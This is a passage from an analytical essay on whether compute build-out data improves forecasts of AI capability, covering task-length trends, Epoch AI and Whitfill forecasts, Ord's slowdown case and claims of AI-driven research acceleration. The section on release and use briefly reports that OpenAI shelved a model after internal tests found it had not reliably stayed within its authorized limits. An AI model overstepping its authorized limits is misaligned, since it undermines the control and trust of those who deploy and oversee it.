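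These losses would be hard to see. With Whitfill and colleagues' slope of 0.45, losing 0.9 orders of magnitude shortens the tasks that a model can complete by a factor of about 2.6, or roughly nine and a half months of progress at the older doubling time of seven months. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was much wider, spanning a factor of 13.

### Forecasts that use compute explicitly

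In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined what could limit the size of training runs, including electricity, chip production and delays in moving data between chips. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would likely be possible by 2030, about as large a jump from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Electricity would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips.

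This forecast concerns what companies could do, which they may choose not to do, as happened with GPT-5. The order of the constraints has also been less stable than the study implied. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive ranked wafers ahead of electricity as a constraint. Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, still found that compute growth could continue to 2030. It named changes in investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most credible reasons for a departure from trend.

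Whitfill and colleagues went a step further and turned a compute forecast into a capability forecast. Their main equation is

growth rate of task length = (past growth rate of task length / past growth rate of compute) × future growth rate of compute

The past rates come from OpenAI's record for 2018–2025, and the future rate comes from the company's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. Those projections imply that compute will grow at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In the resulting forecast, AI reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

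The estimated delay depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the benefit of extra compute declines at larger scales, as the flattening in the data suggests it might, the estimated delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. The spending projections are also out of date, because OpenAI raised its 2030 plans in 2026.

We can't yet tell whether this forecast beats the trend, because the two barely differ before 2028. Both were probably too low at first. A seven-month doubling time, starting from GPT-5's time horizon of about three hours in August 2025, gives 5.4 hours by February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the estimate's wide confidence interval just includes 5.4 hours.

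Ord expects slower progress for a different reason. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and perhaps a little in 2026. He argued that companies could increase reasoning training about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Further gains would then need much larger budgets. He also warned that benchmarks could understate the problem, because reasoning training works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

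One reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, argues that effective compute would keep growing even if investment levelled off. With annual gains of threefold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from better hardware, it would still rise tenfold every 1.6 years. This is persuasive only if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on growing compute. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a more pessimistic forecast than Ord's, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around when companies run out of new text to train on.

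The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, expects much faster progress because AI systems increasingly help to develop their successors. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April, its researchers Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that task lengths double every 4 to 4.5 months. Evidence from inside Anthropic also supports an acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that a METR investigation in November found capabilities there advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the change to AI doing research, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold it back.

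If METR is right, Whitfill and colleagues' model omits something important, because it rules out rapid progress driven by automated research. A forecaster counting chips would also have missed much of the acceleration. But automated researchers run on chips, so compute could become more closely tied to algorithmic progress than it was when people did nearly all the research.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, presents contrary evidence from OpenAI's data on its own employees' work with AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied. Real work is less tidy than a benchmark, and success is harder to define. The comparison covers only a few months at one company, but it illustrates how a forecast that does well on one target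 can do badly on another.

### Capability, release and use

In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. OpenAI evidently had enough accelerators and electricity, so data on the build-out could not have predicted the decision. A forecaster could have been right about the best model OpenAI could build and still have been wrong about the best model the public could use in October.

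The effect on public models didn't last long. OpenAI has since released a successor, presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Epoch AI had published its own tests of that model by 17 November. A longer delay would matter more for forecasts that rely on public scores. METR, too, saw the acceleration clearly only after it included models that Anthropic had not released in its investigation.

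High scores don't guarantee that a model can do a job. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, including the two with the highest ECI scores, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Compute may be a better guide to how much people use AI than to how capable it is. Every answer takes some computing, and in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. While that shortage lasts, new data centers directly increase how much AI people can use. The number of chips is still an incomplete measure, because the capacity to run AI agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. As a result, that capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

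### What compute adds to a trend

Forecasters know the industry's total compute better than the compute behind any one model. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two low values and the two high values gives a range of 3.6 to 16.5 million chip-days. This range exaggerates the uncertainty a little, since both values are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the true amount could easily be half or twice the best guess.

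Compute is fairly predictable one or two years ahead because construction is already under way, and less so beyond that because companies can revise their budgets. Forecasters have no comparable advance evidence of algorithmic progress. They can assume that it will continue at the average rate, but the arrival of reasoning models showed how quickly the relationship between compute and capability can change.

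Compute and capability are moderately linked. Within one family of models, more compute reliably gives better results. Across the industry, the amount of compute may account for a quarter of the uncertainty in effective compute over three years, or considerably more if algorithmic progress depends on compute. The link between capability and the compute used in the final training run alone has been weak since 2023.

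Data on compute has not yet improved on forecasts that simply extend the capability trend. Extending the ECI trend predicted the June 2026 score to within a fraction of a point without any information about chips, and the compute used in leading models' final training runs showed no sign beforehand of the acceleration in 2024. Knowing the build-out is more likely to help forecast a slowdown, because a forecaster can see when a trend would require more compute than will exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so for now they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they started from 25% and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it after about three years, in 2028. Their growth would have to slow before then unless the total grew faster, and a forecaster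 could know this well before benchmark scores showed it.
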